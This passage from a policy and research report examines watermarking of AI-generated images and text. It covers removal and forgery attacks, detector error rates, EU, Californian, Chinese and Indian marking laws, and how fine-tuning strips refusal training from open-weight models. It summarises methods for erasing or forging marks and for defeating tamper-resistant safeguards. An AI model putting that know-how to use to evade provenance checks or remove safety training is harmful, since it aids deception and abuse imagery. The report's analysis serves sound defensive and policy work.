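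*Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team that came fifth out of 65 in a competition removed the StegaStamp watermark from all 150 of its test images with little loss of quality. Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, still rank StegaStamp as the most robust of the 26 watermarks they tested that are added by software to finished images.

Their benchmark is the largest so far. It pits 32 watermarks against 34 alterations, from mild compression to methods that researchers designed for removal, at a nominal false positive rate of 0.01%. The results depend heavily on the kind of alteration:

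| Kind of alteration | What happens to the marks |
|---|---|
| Moderate compression, blur, brightness changes, small crops | Many modern watermarks survive |
| Rotation by an angle other than a right angle | Many otherwise robust watermarks fail |
| A second watermark on top of the first | Most survive a different type, but few survive a second mark of their own type |
| Regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the picture | Marks added to finished images mostly disappear, while some marks built into the generation process hold up much better |

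Abud and colleagues conclude that no watermark resists everything, and they recommend built-in marks wherever a provider can use them. That advice needs qualifying, because built-in marks can be vulnerable to attacks designed for them. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) examined one such attack on targets including Gaussian Shading, which had been among the best at surviving regeneration in Abud and colleagues' benchmark. After the attack, the detector gave the stripped images lower scores than ordinary unmarked ones more than nine times out of ten. The paper proposes a rival watermark, which is a reason to look for weaknesses in existing ones, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

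Paraphrasing often removes watermarks from text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that it erased every mark the detector had initially found from two green-list watermarks, and 58 of 59 from SynthID-Text. The SynthID-Text result tells us little about Gemini or Claude, because the configuration tested found only 20% of the marks even before paraphrasing. The paper also cites a separate test in which SynthID's detector still caught 49.8% of paraphrased texts and 23.2% of translated ones.

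Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and adds that it is debatable whether fully rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person does the rewriting, but a poor one if a second AI model does it in a few seconds.

Within days of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, developers were offering tools that supposedly remove Claude's watermark. Many only strip metadata or hidden characters, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026). Claude's text watermark contains no hidden characters, so these tools don't affect it. Anthropic hadn't released a detector at the time, so buyers couldn't check whether the tools worked.

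### Can anyone build a mark that nobody can remove?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that "strong" watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without significantly reducing the output's quality. A "weak" watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as small edits.

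The assumptions concern what the remover can do:

1. The remover can judge quality, meaning they can tell whether a changed version answers the original request as well as the marked one did.
2. The remover can make small random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time, and a long enough series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

Suppose a student has a watermarked essay. He repeatedly changes a few words at random, keeping each change only if the essay is still as good. The essay drifts through the set of all essays that would get the same grade. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the original essay, so it doesn't depend on the provider's secret key either.

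At this point the detector's own accuracy works against it. A useful detector rarely flags text that somebody wrote without the key. Let *ε* be its false positive rate. Since the student's final essay is now unrelated to the key, the detector treats it like any other unmarked essay, and it passes with a probability of at least

1 − *ε*

If the detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the student evades detection at least 99.9% of the time. The provider could make the detector more sensitive, but it would then wrongly flag more students who wrote their own essays.

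The student doesn't need the key or even need to know which type of watermark the provider uses. He can also use much weaker software than the model that wrote the essay, since checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. The second assumption fails for some requests. If a question has exactly one right answer, no change preserves the quality, but such an answer couldn't carry a watermark either, because adding a mark and removing it both require more than one acceptable answer.

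Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on three text watermarks in a small Llama model. The average z-scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 to between 0.7 and 1.6, which is too low to count as evidence of a mark. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original texts only slightly. The researchers expect removal to get easier as models get better at judging quality.

The usual reply is that hardly anyone behaves like this student. Most people who share an AI-generated picture post it as it is or crop it first, and a weak watermark is enough for them. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive instead. The theorem also concerns answers of equal quality, which may differ in meaning. A student is happy with any essay that gets the grade, but someone spreading a fake video of a minister can accept only changes that keep the minister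 recognisable. That probably doesn't protect the watermark, because he can still change plenty of detail that no viewer cares about.

The reply accurately describes how most people behave now, but it holds only while removal is inconvenient. One skilled person can turn a working method into an app that lets people without that skill remove the mark.

### Forged marks

For some people, forging a mark is more useful than removing one. A politician caught on a genuine recording would benefit if it tested positive as AI-made, and a student could get a classmate into trouble by making the classmate's work test positive.

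Some image watermarks are easy to forge. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, a single leaked watermarked image was enough to forge its mark onto other images, and the detector accepted the forgeries with high confidence. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) argues that the weakness affects the whole family of watermarks that a detector reads from a generator's compressed representation of the image. According to the paper, these methods gain flexibility at the expense of robustness, which makes them vulnerable to both forgery and removal.

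Text watermarks can also be forged. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that someone who sends enough requests to a watermarked model can learn to imitate its mark. They could then add the mark to human writing with a success rate above 80%, for less than $50, according to the United Nations University analysis *Provenance, Not Proof*. The attack worked on schemes previously considered secure. That doesn't prove it would work on Claude's or Gemini's, but a university should be cautious about expelling anyone based on a watermark alone.

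Adjusting the detector's threshold can't prevent both removal and forgery, because a higher threshold makes forgery harder but removal easier, and a lower one does the opposite. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) tested BitMark, a watermark for image models that build a picture piece by piece. The detector's scores for stripped images overlapped with its scores for forged ones, so no threshold could classify both correctly. The paper also describes how an artist could add a forged mark to her own work to keep it out of training datasets, if AI companies avoid training on marked pictures.

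To make forgery harder, Gowal and colleagues tie SynthID's pattern to the content of each image, so that a pattern lifted from one picture shouldn't work on another. They also suggest that providers store fingerprints of the images they generate and trust a mark only if the picture matches one. A genuine photograph with a forged mark would usually fail that check. Signed metadata also resists this kind of forgery, since a forger would need the company's private key. Watermarks hold up better against screenshots, which drop the metadata, so providers have good reason to use both.

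### False alarms

In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had classified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector. The phrase also covers real photographs retouched with Google's AI tools, which its software marks too, but the update suggests that retouching doesn't explain all five cases.

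Small tests can't rule out false positives. The study of pictures on X found no SynthID mark in 200 real photographs, but by the same arithmetic that applies to red-team tests, the false positive rate could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%. In the forensic study of text, the SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%).

How much this matters depends on how many human-made items the detector checks. Suppose a picture agency screens a million real photographs and 10,000 marked AI images, and its detector catches 90% of the marked ones:

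| False positive rate | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 54,000 | 14% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99% |

Now suppose there are only 100 marked images among the million photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector still flags 1,000 unmarked pictures, along with 90 AI-made ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct. The detector's error rates are unchanged, but there are fewer marked images to find. An error rate that is acceptable for adding a small label to a holiday picture can be indefensible for disqualifying a photographer from a prize.

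Published false positive rates may also be too low. Abud and colleagues calculated their thresholds by assuming that each bit a detector reads from an unmarked picture is a fair coin toss. Gowal and colleagues object that real bits usually don't behave this way, and they measured false alarms on actual images instead. This method is sounder but needs many images. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a test on 10,000 photographs would produce one false alarm on average, and often none.

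### Who should be able to use a detector?

Fact-checkers can use a detector to identify marked content, but a forger can also use it to alter a picture, check the result and try again until it passes. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) warns that this works to some extent even if the public can't see how the detector operates, because enough queries reveal something about how to evade it. Keeping the detector private avoids this problem but leaves most people who encounter a suspicious video with no way to check it. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI could detect invisible marks in videos from its generator Sora "with high accuracy" but kept the tool to itself.

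OpenAI, Meta and TikTok now have public checkers, although OpenAI's doesn't accept video yet. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. It recognises marks from four companies and bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). But coverage is still poor. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 large providers and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other providers' detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator (Indicator, *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*).

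Limits on detector queries stop people from testing thousands of variations an hour, but they are less effective against someone patient. Participants in the 2024 competition could check their results against the official detector only five times a day and still removed the marks, though it presumably helped that some of them knew which type of watermark had been used.

A provider can update its detector, but it can't change the marks in images people have already shared, and by October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. If someone works out how to forge today's mark, all of these become harder to trust. Gowal and colleagues list cryptographic watermarks as future work. Anyone could check these watermarks without gaining the ability to create them, which would help against forgery, but someone trying to remove a mark could still use the public check to see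 whether it was gone.

For images, a public detector with query limits seems worth the risk, because a mark is of little use if hardly anyone can check it. The case is weaker for text. Paraphrasing defeats the mark, and the members of the public most likely to use a text detector are people who suspect someone of cheating and may not know how little a positive result proves. So Anthropic's decision to restrict its text detector to approved organisations makes some sense, whatever its motives.

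### What a removable mark is still good for

A mark that a determined person can remove still works well when most people have no reason to remove it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of keeping AI-generated material out of training data. If 95% of marks survive ordinary handling, a developer can filter out 95% of the marked material, and the rest does little harm. Labels on social media work in much the same way. So do the checks that help NCMEC's analysts sort synthetic files from real ones, as long as the offender used a mainstream generator and didn't remove the mark. Marks also make cheating and disinformation somewhat harder, especially for people who want to produce a lot of it, but they are a bad basis for a criminal conviction.

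People can avoid having to remove a mark by using a generator that doesn't add one, sometimes just by choosing a different version of the same product. According to the report in the AI Incident Database, the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor the signed metadata. Suppose 40 of 100 fake videos come from tools that add a mark and 60 from tools that don't. A detector that catches 90% of the marked videos finds 36 fakes. Improving it to catch every marked video would raise that to 40, but the other 60 would still go undetected.

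Those 60 may even become more convincing. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worries that marks and detectors give people false confidence in whatever looks genuine. As honest companies label their output more reliably, it becomes more natural to assume that an unlabelled video came from a camera.

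## What do marking laws require, and are they working?

Marking laws are meant to reduce the number of generators that don't mark their output. In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the EU market had until 2 December, when the separate ban on sexual abuse imagery took effect.

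The article covers providers of any size, wherever they are based, if they offer a generator in the EU or intend people there to use its output. A company that retrains another firm's generator and sells the result under its own name counts as a provider. A social network that only hosts a generated picture has no duty under this article, and neither does the person who prompted the generator to make it.

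The Act exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider doesn't have to mark a photograph if its software only removed red-eye, blurred a face or added colour to a black-and-white original, but does if the software removed a person, swapped a face or changed somebody's body shape. Correcting a text's grammar is exempt, but summarising the text isn't. The Commission also exempts translations. Anthropic's watermark ends up in text that Claude translates, so the company marks more than it has to.

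The article does not cover single words, image captions, source code or output that only machines read. These rules do not affect whether the content itself is legal, so an abuse image remains illegal even if it is correctly marked.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began, but postponed formal adoption until the translations were finished (European Commission, 2026).

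### The four tests

A provider's marks and detector, taken together, have to be:

- **Effective:** the detector finds the provider's marks, and people can use it to tell which content the system made.
- **Reliable:** it separates AI content from other content accurately when nobody has altered the file, across everything the system produces.
- **Robust:** it still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
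- **Interoperable:** detection works across different companies' systems, whichever marking technique each company uses.

The Act requires this only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a start-up can't argue that its engineers don't know how to add a watermark. "State of the art" means accepted good practice, so providers don't have to adopt the latest research.

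The Act doesn't give an error rate for any of the four tests, so many cases will probably depend on its wording about feasibility. For example, Meta's detector missed 55% of the company's own images after Reuters cropped them heavily. Meta would struggle to argue that nothing better is feasible if a rival's mark survives the same crop at a reasonable cost, but it would have a good defence if no mark survives. A regulator would need a common benchmark to tell these situations apart, and none exists yet.

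### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the four tests into detailed commitments. It was published on 10 June, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that signs must carry out every measure introduced with "will", while measures introduced with "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

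The main mandatory measure is to mark most content twice. Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because one may survive when the other doesn't. Plain text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. One mark is also enough for a closed product that gives instructions and whose output stays inside it, such as a car's navigation system. A provider may eventually use a single technique for other content if it can prove that it works at least as well as two.

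The Code requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, and accepts that it will be less reliable than in a long document. Lawyers disagree about shorter text. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) treats texts under 200 tokens as exempt, whereas Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* takes the Code to require a watermark that may be less reliable. The Code's wording, "with the exception of very short text", fits Freshfields' reading better. The threshold is sensible because the detector in Chen and colleagues' tests missed far more watermarked texts at 150 tokens than at 250.

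Signatories must also provide a detector for every kind of mark they use. If the public may see a generator's output, the detector must be free and open to the public. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users and high running costs may charge people who submit very large numbers of files. It must still give free and unlimited access to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools, universities and civil society groups. For plain text, signatories may restrict the detector to verified experts, as Anthropic does.

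The provider must delete an uploaded file as soon as it has checked it. On request, it must supply a signed record of the result, which a newspaper could keep in case someone later disputes its story. If the provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise the old marks. If the provider goes out of business, it must hand the detector to the authorities.

Some of the mandatory measures protect marks after release. If a user uploads a picture that has provenance metadata, the generator must keep the metadata where feasible. Signatories must prohibit people from removing metadata marks, and must not offer or advertise removal tools.

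Before release and regularly afterwards, signatories test their marks against cropping, rotation, screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and deliberate removal and forgery. These tests are demanding, and some current marks do badly on them. But providers choose their own benchmarks until recognised ones emerge, and the Code requires "low error rates" without saying how low.

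The optional measures include keeping fingerprints or logs of outputs, recording which company's system made a file and when, and using forensic software to look for signs of AI in unmarked files. The Code also encourages providers to offer a button that adds a visible label. It encourages, but does not require, signatories that run social networks to preserve metadata there, so Meta can sign the Code without promising that Instagram will preserve anyone's marks.

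### One place to check a picture

So that fact-checkers no longer have to try each company's tool in turn, a problem that IPTC (2026) also notes, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, in at least one of these ways:

1. A standard access method sends the picture to the relevant companies' detectors and returns their answers in a common form.
2. A publicly readable "signpost" in the content tells software which detector to use.
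3. Several companies run a shared detector that other signatories can join.
4. Some other arrangement achieves about the same result.

The March 2026 draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video, according to Freshfields. The final version makes this optional. That may be a pity, because a public watermark that directs software to the right detector saves time and limits false alarms. Suppose each of 100 providers had its own detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If their errors were independent, a genuine photograph checked by all of them would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Software that follows the public watermark runs only one detector, so the risk stays at 0.1%. But if someone removes that watermark, the software has to try every detector.

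### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, according to the European Commission. The total is 266 organisations, because 56 signed both. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes videos with AI presenters. Meta signed even though it had refused to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI models, as Euronews (2025) reported.

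The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Article 50(2) still applies to any of their generators on the EU market, and they may be complying with it, since a company can add good marks without signing the Code. But the absence of Midjourney and ElevenLabs matters because many people use Midjourney to make images and ElevenLabs to make voices. The 103 provider signatories include Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, so their number is a poor measure of how much AI content the Code covers.

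Signing the Code makes dealing with regulators easier for a provider, because they will mainly check whether it has kept its commitments. They may also reduce a fine for that reason. A provider that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code measure by measure, and can expect more requests for information. Gleiss Lutz expects regulators to use the Code as the practical standard for everyone, but says some companies may do better by defending their own reading of the Act than by accepting all the Code's detail. Regulators can still find that a company that followed the Code committed a violation.

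### California, China and India

Other marking laws differ most over who has to act and whether people can see the mark.

| Law | Who is bound | What must be marked | Public detector? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers of any size | Images, audio, video and text, with a machine-readable mark | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California | Providers with over a million monthly users | Images, audio and video, with a hidden mark | Yes, free | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
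| China | Generators and platforms; users must declare AI content | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, with metadata and often a visible label | No | Set by other laws |
| India | Services that offer generation tools; large social networks | Realistic images, audio and video, with a visible label and metadata | No | Loss of immunity for users' content |

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with no extra time for older systems. The hidden mark must contain the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The EU requires far less, since most of that information is optional under the Code. Providers must also let users add a visible label. If a licensee disables the marks, the provider must revoke its licence within 96 hours of finding out. The law doesn't cover text, so a company whose model generates only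 text has no duties under it.

A large provider that offered no detector for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day. This is a small cost for a company with billions in revenue, though a court could count several violations a day.

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and rely much more on platforms. AI providers must put a record in each file's metadata and add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead the public. Platforms then check uploads for the record and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the record is missing but the user has declared the content as AI-generated, or the platform detects signs of AI, the notice says that the content may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. A user can ask a provider for a file without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's duty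 to label it and then keep logs for at least six months.

The hidden record is the weak point because it is metadata, which a screenshot removes. The Chinese rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. The three levels of notice are still a good idea, because they let a platform express uncertainty instead of choosing between a firm label and none.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that offer tools for making realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results prominently and, as far as technically feasible, attach permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, check the answer with software and label synthetic posts. The government dropped an earlier draft requirement that the label cover at least 10% of the picture.

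The Indian rules also require these services to use technical measures against the creation of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery. The rules therefore cover both prevention and marking, though the label requirement applies only to content that is lawful to make. They also carry an unusual penalty. A service that breaks them can lose its legal immunity for what users post, which could cost a large social network far more than California's penalty of $5,000 a day.

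### Are providers complying?

The largest American providers now add marks, but to different types of content. Google marks images, video and text, Anthropic marks text and image files, and OpenAI and Meta mark at least their images. Indicator's March audit found that Meta's generator attached an older metadata field. If the generator still does this instead of attaching signed C2PA records, it falls short of the Code that Meta has signed.

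Detectors were further behind. In August, Indicator and WITNESS found that seven large providers had no dedicated public detector. Those providers weren't necessarily breaking EU law, because older systems had until December to comply. California allowed no such delay, so any of the seven that generated images, audio or video for Californians and had more than a million monthly users already had to offer the public a free detector.

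Google bars bulk queries on its public detector. As a signatory, it has to give fact-checkers and researchers unlimited access, so they need a separate way to query the detector.

Marking can also be missed when several companies contribute to one product. Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, and the Code only encourages companies that supply models on their own to build in a watermark. If a small firm rents a model and turns it into a photo app, that firm is responsible for the marking. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes how three competent suppliers in a chain can each assume that one of the others is doing the marking.

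As with the ban on abusive imagery, national authorities do most of the enforcing, but the AI Office takes over where one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The maximum fine is less than half the maximum for breaking the ban, and small firms again face the lower of the two limits. No European authority appears to have announced a case over missing marks by 5 December 2026, only three days after the transition ended, so Garina's doubts about how authorities will interpret the rules are still unanswered.

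Even full compliance would leave a lot of unmarked content in circulation. Nobody has to mark content that AI systems produced before 2 August 2026, and older systems could lawfully keep producing unmarked files until December.

### A mark that viewers can't see

Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the EU's approach "Machine-Only Transparency". A provider can comply fully with Article 50(2) even if someone who receives an AI-generated picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The objection has some support in the Act, which says that people must get the information clearly "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". Most people would take this to mean when they first see the picture, but the Commission takes it to mean when someone decides to check the picture and opens a detector. That interpretation makes the duty workable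 but does little for people who have no reason to be suspicious.

Another part of the Act, Article 50(4), deals with visible labels. Deployers have to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Both duties have applied since 2 August. A company that puts a fake celebrity in an advertisement has to tell viewers. But a person acting in a purely private capacity usually doesn't count as a deployer, so the friend in Ball's group chat would often get no label either.

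The EU offers a free icon with the letters "AI" for these labels. In user tests, people understood it better when a word such as "modified" appeared beside it, according to Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Code still accepts the icon alone, which seems strange given such a clear result.

A better reply to Ball is that platforms need hidden marks to add visible labels automatically. Someone who wants to deceive people won't add a label, but a platform can find the watermark and add one. The AI Act doesn't require platforms to look for marks, so Instagram's poor result in Indicator's March audit wasn't a breach of the Act's marking duties. However, the Digital Services Act obliges the very largest platforms to reduce serious risks from disinformation, and labels are one way to do that.

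China and India already require platforms to display labels. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to check for provenance data that follows recognised standards, tell users when it is present and not knowingly remove it. Platforms that build this for California could switch it on in Europe at little extra cost. That would help ordinary viewers more than another improvement in watermark detection.

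## What remains of the safeguards when a model's weights are published?

California requires a provider to revoke the licence of anyone who disables its marks. If that person has downloaded the model's weights, the model goes on working without a licence, and the provider can't see what it produces. A downloader inherits whatever the developer trained into the weights. Everything that runs as separate software is optional:

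| Safeguard | Does a downloader get it? | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output filters | Only as optional software | Leaving them out |
| Account bans, usage logs, fingerprint databases | No | |
| Training-data filtering | Yes | Further training on the missing material |
| Concept erasure and refusal training | Yes | A little further training, sometimes even on harmless data |
| Signed metadata and separately added watermarks | Only as optional software | Leaving them out |
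| Watermarks trained into the weights | Yes | Further training, or merging with another model |

Even a downloader who wants to label pictures honestly can't sign them in the developer's name. To allow this, the developer would have to hand out its private key, and then anyone could forge its signature.

### The first Stable Diffusion releases

Two image generators released in 2022 show the difference. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered the training data, prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got it to produce some sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make fake nudes of specific people.

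Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August, with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. People who ran their own copies could switch the filter off, and nobody could enforce the terms. Within weeks, other developers released software for training such models to depict a particular person. Versions derived from the first Stable Diffusion models became effective tools for making fake intimate images. Stability AI also largely hadn't removed sexual content from its training data, as OpenAI had, so openness wasn't the only difference between the two companies' models.

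Few people who adapt a model for sexual content keep its filter. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, from pornography to copying copyrighted characters. Of the 1,141 that were complete models, only 45 included the standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

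A filter is still worth publishing alongside a model. A small firm that builds a photo app has no reason to remove it and may lack the staff to write its own.

### Training that resists tampering

Refusal training and concept erasure remain in the published weights, but they are fragile. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that even leading methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a language model on ordinary, harmless datasets can also weaken its refusals, so a company may lose a safeguard without noticing.

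Some researchers therefore simulate the attack during training. They repeatedly fine-tune the model towards forbidden content, as an attacker would, and adjust the weights so that the attempt fails. Papers proposing tamper-resistant methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when outside researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

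The gap exists partly because a defence built against one attack can fail against another. The tests also vary so much that their results are hard to compare. To make results easier to compare, *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight language models, some with added defences.

Most of this work concerns text, but Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 method for image models that resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content and still let the model learn harmless subjects. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's own developers, and the record of text defences suggests that outsiders would get a lower figure. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt that computing time alone will deter many people.

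Filtering the training data has lasted longer in text models, where O'Brien and colleagues' filtering withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. In Creţu and colleagues' image models, fine-tuning nearly erased the effect of filtering out images of children. No published method therefore gives a developer good grounds to promise that a safeguard against sexual imagery will survive a determined user.

### Watermarks in the weights

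When separate software adds the watermark to a model's output, users can leave it out as easily as a filter. Developers have therefore tried to train models to watermark their own output, however people run them.

In *OpenStamp*, the developer changes only the last layer of a language model. This layer takes the model's internal summary of the text so far, a list of numbers *h*, and multiplies it by a large matrix *U* to give every possible token a score. The developer adds a second matrix, *D*, and the scores become

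(*U* + *D*)*h* = *Uh* + *Dh*

*Uh* gives each token's ordinary score, and *Dh* raises the scores of tokens on a secret green list. The meaning of the text so far determines which of several lists has the most influence, so a paraphrase tends to keep much of the watermark. The developer publishes only the sum of the matrices *U* and *D*, so users can't separate them.

This works only if the developer has never published the unmarked model, because anyone with both versions could compare them and recover *D*. It therefore doesn't help with the open models people already have.

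*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) sets out four common changes that such a mark should survive: compressing the weights, deleting some of them, merging the model with another, and fine-tuning. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, tested their method and three earlier ones on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using passages of about 200 tokens. These are the shares of marked texts that the detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%:

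| Change to the model | OpenStamp | Three earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 85–99% |
| Compression | 100% | 84–99% |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions, tested on news-like text | 100% | 78–97% |
| The same fine-tuning, tested on answers to instructions | 70% | 9–71% |

The last row matters most because people mainly use chatbots by giving them instructions. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 60 million tokens of web text to try to remove the marks. All four marks weakened, but OpenStamp's remained the easiest to detect.

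OpenStamp's detector compares how probable a text is under the marked model and under the unmarked one. Only the developer has both models, so everyone else has to rely on the developer to run the test. Bakshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the score has no fixed false positive rate, because unmarked texts from different sources score differently. The score is therefore poor evidence that a student used the model.

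Merging damages watermarks more than compression does. It combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, so that the result has, for example, one model's skill at mathematics and another's skill at German. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. Someone who merges a watermarked model may remove the watermark without knowing it was there.

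Scharff and colleagues also rehearse the problem during training. At each step they form a temporary mixture

*α* × (marked model) + (1 − *α*) × (original model)

with a randomly chosen *α* between 0 and 1, and adjust the marked model so that the mixture's output carries the watermark too. With one common way of merging, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average and by 51 at best, compared with ordinary training.

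But fine-tuning alone had already made the watermark much harder to detect. The detector caught about 98% of marked texts before fine-tuning. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on a subject such as mathematics, the detector caught only 15–25% of the model's texts on that subject and 28–40% of its other texts. These results look much worse than OpenStamp's, but the two teams used different models, watermarks and training data.

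There is less evidence for images. Casper and colleagues mention watermarks trained into image generators but give no figures for how much fine-tuning they survive. Stable Signature's watermark might survive reasonably well when users aren't trying to avoid it, because people who adapt a generator usually retrain the part that removes noise, not the decoder, which adds the watermark.

### How modified models spread

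Most modified image models are adapters, small files that change how a base model behaves. Adapters made up 95% of Wang and colleagues' collection. They are quick to download, and an ordinary home computer can be enough to make one.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable models built to imitate real people, nearly all on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 models the researchers examined more closely, 96% targeted women. Some models imitated Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many model descriptions hinted at sexual use, although the sites' terms forbade it.

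Other sites then copy the models. Wang and colleagues found that 41% of their collection consisted of mirrored copies. Even the models' makers can't control the copying. Four of them added politically sensitive Chinese phrases to their models' descriptions, partly in the hope that stricter sites would delete unauthorised re-uploads.

### What hosting sites refuse and remove

Australia requires model-hosting sites to forbid abusive uses and act on violations, but in most places the sites set their own rules. Wang and colleagues compared the policies of seven sites. All seven restricted deepfakes of real people, and five explicitly banned sexual content involving minors. The researchers nevertheless found 1,105 models whose descriptions advertised such content, though this count may include cartoon styles. They used an AI model to label the descriptions, and a manual check showed that about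 one in eight of its labels was wrong.

Civitai's experience is the best test so far of what a ban achieves. In the spring of 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, the site tightened its rules and banned models designed to imitate real people. The day after the first change, many of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. Users also saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, but Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some of these models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

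A year later, the archive listed 8,318 of the models in Wang and colleagues' collection, including 997 that Civitai had removed. The share of removed models is much higher among those that people pass around for sexual use. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined 1,451 sexual models shared on the forum 4chan. Nearly all the links led to a single archive, and 63% of the models shared there had disappeared from their original site at least once.

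The ban may still have had a considerable effect on what people come across by chance. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models imitating real people on eight sites, compared with the almost 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted before the ban. The two teams searched in different ways, so these counts don't measure a decline, but the difference in method seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face that same month for terms associated with abusive imagery and got more than 29,000 results, though a suggestive name doesn't prove what a model was built for.

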